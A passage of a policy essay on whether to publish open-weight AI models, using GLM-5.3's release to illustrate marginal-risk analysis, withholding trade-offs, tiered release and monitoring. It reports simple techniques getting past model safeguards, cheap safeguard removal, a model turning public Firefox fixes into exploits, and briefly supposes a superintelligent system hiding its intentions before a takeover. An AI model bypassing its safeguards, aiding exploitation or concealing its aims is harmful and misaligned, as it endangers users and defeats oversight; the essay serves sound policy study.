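Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but an American government assessment published twelve days earlier had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

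Researchers at Epoch AI then tested whether an AI model could exploit a software flaw once the fix was public. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before most users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into attacks on six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 worth of computing power. An attacker could read a user's files and steal their saved passwords if the user just loaded a malicious page.

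Others doubted that these abilities would cause a disaster. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month with little sign of unusual harm. He argued that even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He pointed out that people who had warned of a catastrophe had in effect made a prediction that events could prove false.

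Security workers then faced a rush of critical flaws in widely used software such as PHP and GitLab, which they called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He noted that an attacker who finds a flaw in a browser still has to get people to visit the page. He also took reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that defenders were responding.

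Measuring how much harm GLM-5.3 caused requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. The quiet month doesn't rule out harm, because criminals may need time to adopt a model and victims often discover a break-in much later. Closed models find flaws too, so a rise in reported flaws in the busy month may have little to do with any one release.

### How to measure marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for making this comparison. GLM-5.3 can serve as an example of how it works.

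The analyst identifies the threat by specifying who might do what to whom. For example, criminals might use GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into attacks on people who haven't received the update. "Cyberattacks" is too vague.

The analyst estimates the existing risk, which is how often the harm would happen without the model. Skilled hackers could already study published fixes, and some criminals could trick a closed model into helping them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of two leading closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

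Part of judging a release is describing the existing defenses. Firefox usually updates itself, which limits how long most people are exposed. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, though this protects people only once someone fixes the flaws.

**A release can be judged by evidence of the risk it adds.** The model has to be compared with something attackers could actually use. GLM-5.3 looks like a substantial increase over GLM-5.2, which scored zero on Anthropic's harder test. It shows no increase over Mythos Preview, but criminals did not have Mythos Preview, so that comparison measures how far GLM-5.3 had caught up, not what its release added. The most informative experiment would have similar people use either GLM-5.3 or the best tools they already had, then count how many in each group completed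 an attack.

**A release can be judged partly by how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.** Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and defenders can run GLM-5.3 on their own code. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, calls that overstated. Delangue's argument is stronger for a browser that updates itself than for a hospital whose old equipment can't run new software.

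**A judgment about a release should state its uncertainties and assumptions.** For GLM-5.3, these include how many criminals will use the model and how soon a comparable one would have appeared anyway.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier research on misuse and found that most of it left out some of the steps. For example, researchers might show that a model wrote convincing scam emails but not check whether scammers already had convincing emails. Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves in early 2024. They thought open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but found that they added substantially to the risk from fake sexual images of real people. Their conclusion about software flaws was reasonable for the models of that time, but GLM-5.3 would need a new assessment.

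Governments and developers soon took up the idea. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used it in a 2024 report on open weights. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They compared the result with open models that people could already download and found at most a small increase in biological ability, which contributed to the decision to publish.

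### When every release raises the baseline

Judging releases by marginal risk has a weakness when many developers do it in turn. Suppose one company publishes a model slightly more dangerous than anything available, and its rivals then measure their own models against that one. Each can truthfully report a small increase even as the total risk grows.

The measure can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to adjust them only if this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but a competitor could then make the same judgment about its own safeguards.

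Despite this objection, marginal risk can still be the right measure for a single decision. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one protects nobody. But a government also has to look at the whole series of releases, because it can make a rule for all of them. It could measure the risk each new model adds to what is available today, and the risk it adds to what was available on a fixed earlier date. If the first number were small and the second large, the danger would have grown through many small steps.

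A developer can also misuse the prospect of a future substitute. If two companies each publish a model because they expect the other to do so soon, both expectations come true, though both companies might otherwise have held back. A forecast of a substitute is more convincing when the other developer has already announced a release date.

### An invented example

Some numbers can show how these considerations combine. The following case is invented, and none of its figures describes a real model.

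Suppose criminals make 200 serious attempts a year to break into a certain kind of company. Today 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs society $50 million. A developer is considering publishing a model that would raise the success rate to 5 percent, and expects somebody else to publish an equally capable one in six months.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra successful attacks per year | 200 × (5% − 2%) | 6 |
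| Extra harm per year | 6 × $50 million | $300 million |
| Harm averted by withholding for six months | $300 million × ½ | $150 million |
| Expected cost per year of an added 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster | 0.1% × $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Disaster cost averted in six months | $1 billion × ½ | $500 million |
| Total averted by withholding | $150 million + $500 million | $650 million |

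The developer then has to subtract what people lose by waiting. On these figures, publishing the model does more good than harm only if ordinary users and defenders would gain more than $650 million from having it six months sooner, a rate of $1.3 billion a year.

Several of these inputs could change the answer. If publication also led criminals to make 300 attempts a year rather than 200, there would be 15 successes a year instead of 4, and the extra harm from ordinary attacks would rise from $300 million to $550 million a year. If instead attempts stayed at 200 and defenders used the model to hold the success rate to 3 percent, the extra harm would fall to $100 million a year.

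The chance of disaster matters more than all of these, and it is the number people know least about. Six months of delay would avert $50 million of expected disaster costs if the chance is 0.01 percent a year, and $5 billion if it is 1 percent. No test can reliably distinguish between such small probabilities, so two careful people could agree on every measurement and still reach opposite decisions.

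The benefits are also hard to value in money. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. That benefit has no market price, and it comes from having many open models over many years. Delaying one model by six months would therefore sacrifice little of it, but a permanent ban could eliminate most of it.

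The length of the delay is uncertain. The lags that AISI and Barry estimated for cyber abilities measure how long open developers take to match a closed model, not how long they take to match each other. Withholding an open model could delay attackers for longer if it is far ahead of other open models, but might delay them by only a few weeks if the company has several close rivals.

### Who does withholding delay?

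The invented example assumes that everyone would get a substitute on the same day. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights or use another country's model, while a small charity with a website to protect has neither option. If capable attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding gives those attackers an advantage.

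In the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a rate λ. The chance that a group still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the AI model's benefit that the group gains from publication, measured at that time. In the main calculation, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, who need about 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who need about 1.43 years.

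After one year, then, the average sophisticated attacker has gained 39 percent of the model's full usefulness from publication, and the average defender has gained 50 percent. This supports the argument that publication helps defenders more. But less skilled, opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so they gain nearly all of its usefulness from publication. Whether that outweighs the gain to defenders depends on how much damage these attackers can do with the model.

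Commey compares four policies: keeping the model under controlled access, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with few restrictions. In this comparison, sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, but the safeguards may still discourage casual attackers. Each policy came out best for some combination of inputs, and how often it did so depended heavily on the range of inputs considered plausible. Because the rates are assumptions, we can't use the comparison to determine whether Z.ai was right. It does show that developers should try to measure how soon each group would get a substitute and how quickly defenders could act.

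The head start works only if defenders finish deploying their protection before publication and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need three months on average and attackers find substitutes at the rate in the main calculation, a two-week head start, like the one Z.ai gave its partners, would give a typical defender about a 14 percent chance of finishing in time. A six-month head start would raise that chance to about 74 percent. The three-month average is invented, but two weeks would be too short for many defenders under any similar assumption.

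A developer and a public official may also reach different decisions from the same figures. The developer earns the profits from a release but bears only part of the harm, so it has a reason to go ahead even when society would be better off waiting.

### Testing and tiered release

Dario Amodei favors a rule that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be tested before release. For an open-weight model, the testers have to remove the safeguards first, since attackers will. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. A test that only checked whether the model refused harmful requests would have measured a protection that anyone with that much money could remove.

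Tests can miss abilities that appear later, when somebody combines the model with better tools or trains it further. Someone also has to decide beforehand how much danger is too much. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after evaluating it, so either Z.ai judged the danger acceptable or the evaluation did not determine its decision. A limit constrains a developer more if the developer commits to it before seeing the results, or if someone else sets it.

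Tiered release spreads the decision over time. A developer first gives access to its own staff, then to vetted defenders, then to the public through a hosted service, and publishes the weights only if the earlier stages go well. Many experts favor some version of this approach. It lets the developer learn from real use and gives defenders time to fix the flaws the model finds.

Publication is the last step and the only irreversible one, so it needs stronger evidence than the earlier steps. A date fixed in advance is a poor substitute for that evidence. A developer could instead wait to publish until defenders have met a goal, such as fixing most of the serious flaws the model found in important programs.

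OpenAI and Anthropic chose to permanently restrict their most capable hacking models to registered organizations. This avoids an irreversible release but gives the two companies lasting power to decide who counts as a defender.

### Monitoring before restricting

The NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, studied open weights under an executive order from President Joe Biden. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that there was not enough evidence either to restrict them or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to collect evidence about risks and benefits, evaluate it against set thresholds, and act if the evidence justified it, possibly by restricting access to some models.

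This avoids giving up the benefits of open models because of dangers that may never appear. The agency's caution was sensible in 2024, when open models were much weaker. But the government can't wait for evidence of harm from a published model and then act against that model. To be useful, monitoring has to detect a danger in closed models and lead to a decision before open ones catch up.

Mythos Preview served as such a warning in April 2026, about four months before Z.ai published a model with similar results on Anthropic's tests. Four months was enough time for defenders to find thousands of flaws, but a government that began debating its response only in April would probably not have finished. A monitoring agency therefore needs to settle its thresholds and response before the warning comes. An American agency would also have needed China's cooperation to influence Z.ai's decision to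 publish, though it could still have helped American companies prepare.

### Waiting for a small disaster

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk, argues for doing less. He doubts that publishing ever more capable weights can continue forever. But he argues that the public resists paying to prevent a disaster until a small one has happened, and then supports strong action, perhaps too strong. He therefore thinks people worried about AI should use their limited political influence only on dangers for which waiting until that first "foreshock" would be too late.

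He thinks a superintelligent system planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready to succeed. With hacking, he thinks criminals might do billions of dollars of damage using open models, but the government would act long before the internet collapsed. Or defenders might cope, and society would keep the benefits of models that people can own.

Biological terrorism worries him more, but he argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that a small attack would then bring a ban. The typical biological attack by a non-state group has killed nobody. The best counterargument, in his view, is that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so AI might go from helping attackers slightly to helping them enormously before any small attack happens. He thinks it more likely that AI would also make attacks more frequent,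 or that hacking would alarm people first.

Astral Codex Ten makes a good prediction about politics, but the proposal depends too much on a ban working after the foreshock. A government could stop later releases in its own country, but the model that caused the first disaster would still be on people's computers. If that model was already capable of something worse, the warning would have come too late. The typical death toll is also the wrong figure to rely on, because most of the expected harm from biological weapons comes from rare attacks that spread.

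A foreshock may also be hard to recognize. At the end of October 2026, commentators still disagreed about whether the month's security failures were an early result of AI or a manageable increase in an old problem. The proposal would work better if its supporters said in advance which event would change their minds, and if defenders prepared in the meantime.

### Accepting deaths to prevent more

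Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, reached a similar position through different reasoning in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He guessed that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths in expectation. This is an average over possible outcomes, and a small chance of a pandemic accounts for much of it, so the most likely death toll could be far lower.

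US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At that value, Greenblatt's estimate amounts to more than $1 trillion of expected harm, about a thousand times the yearly disaster cost in the invented example. Still, he would not campaign against such releases in general. He thought open weights would help outside researchers learn to control AI systems and help the public and governments see more clearly what AI can do. Both might reduce the chance of an AI takeover, which could kill far more people. He expected the balance of benefits and harms to change for much more capable models.

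The arithmetic can support him. With more than eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by little more than a thousandth of a percentage point would save as many lives in expectation as the 100,000 lost. But nobody can measure an effect that small or be sure of its direction. Publication might increase the chance of a takeover by letting people run powerful systems without supervision or by helping more developers build stronger ones. The deaths in his estimate are uncertain too, but they result from a fairly specific sequence of events, parts of which researchers can test. A developer that justifies publication by the larger but vaguer benefit of reducing extinction risk should be able to say which safety research needs the weights and why vetted researchers couldn't do it with private access.
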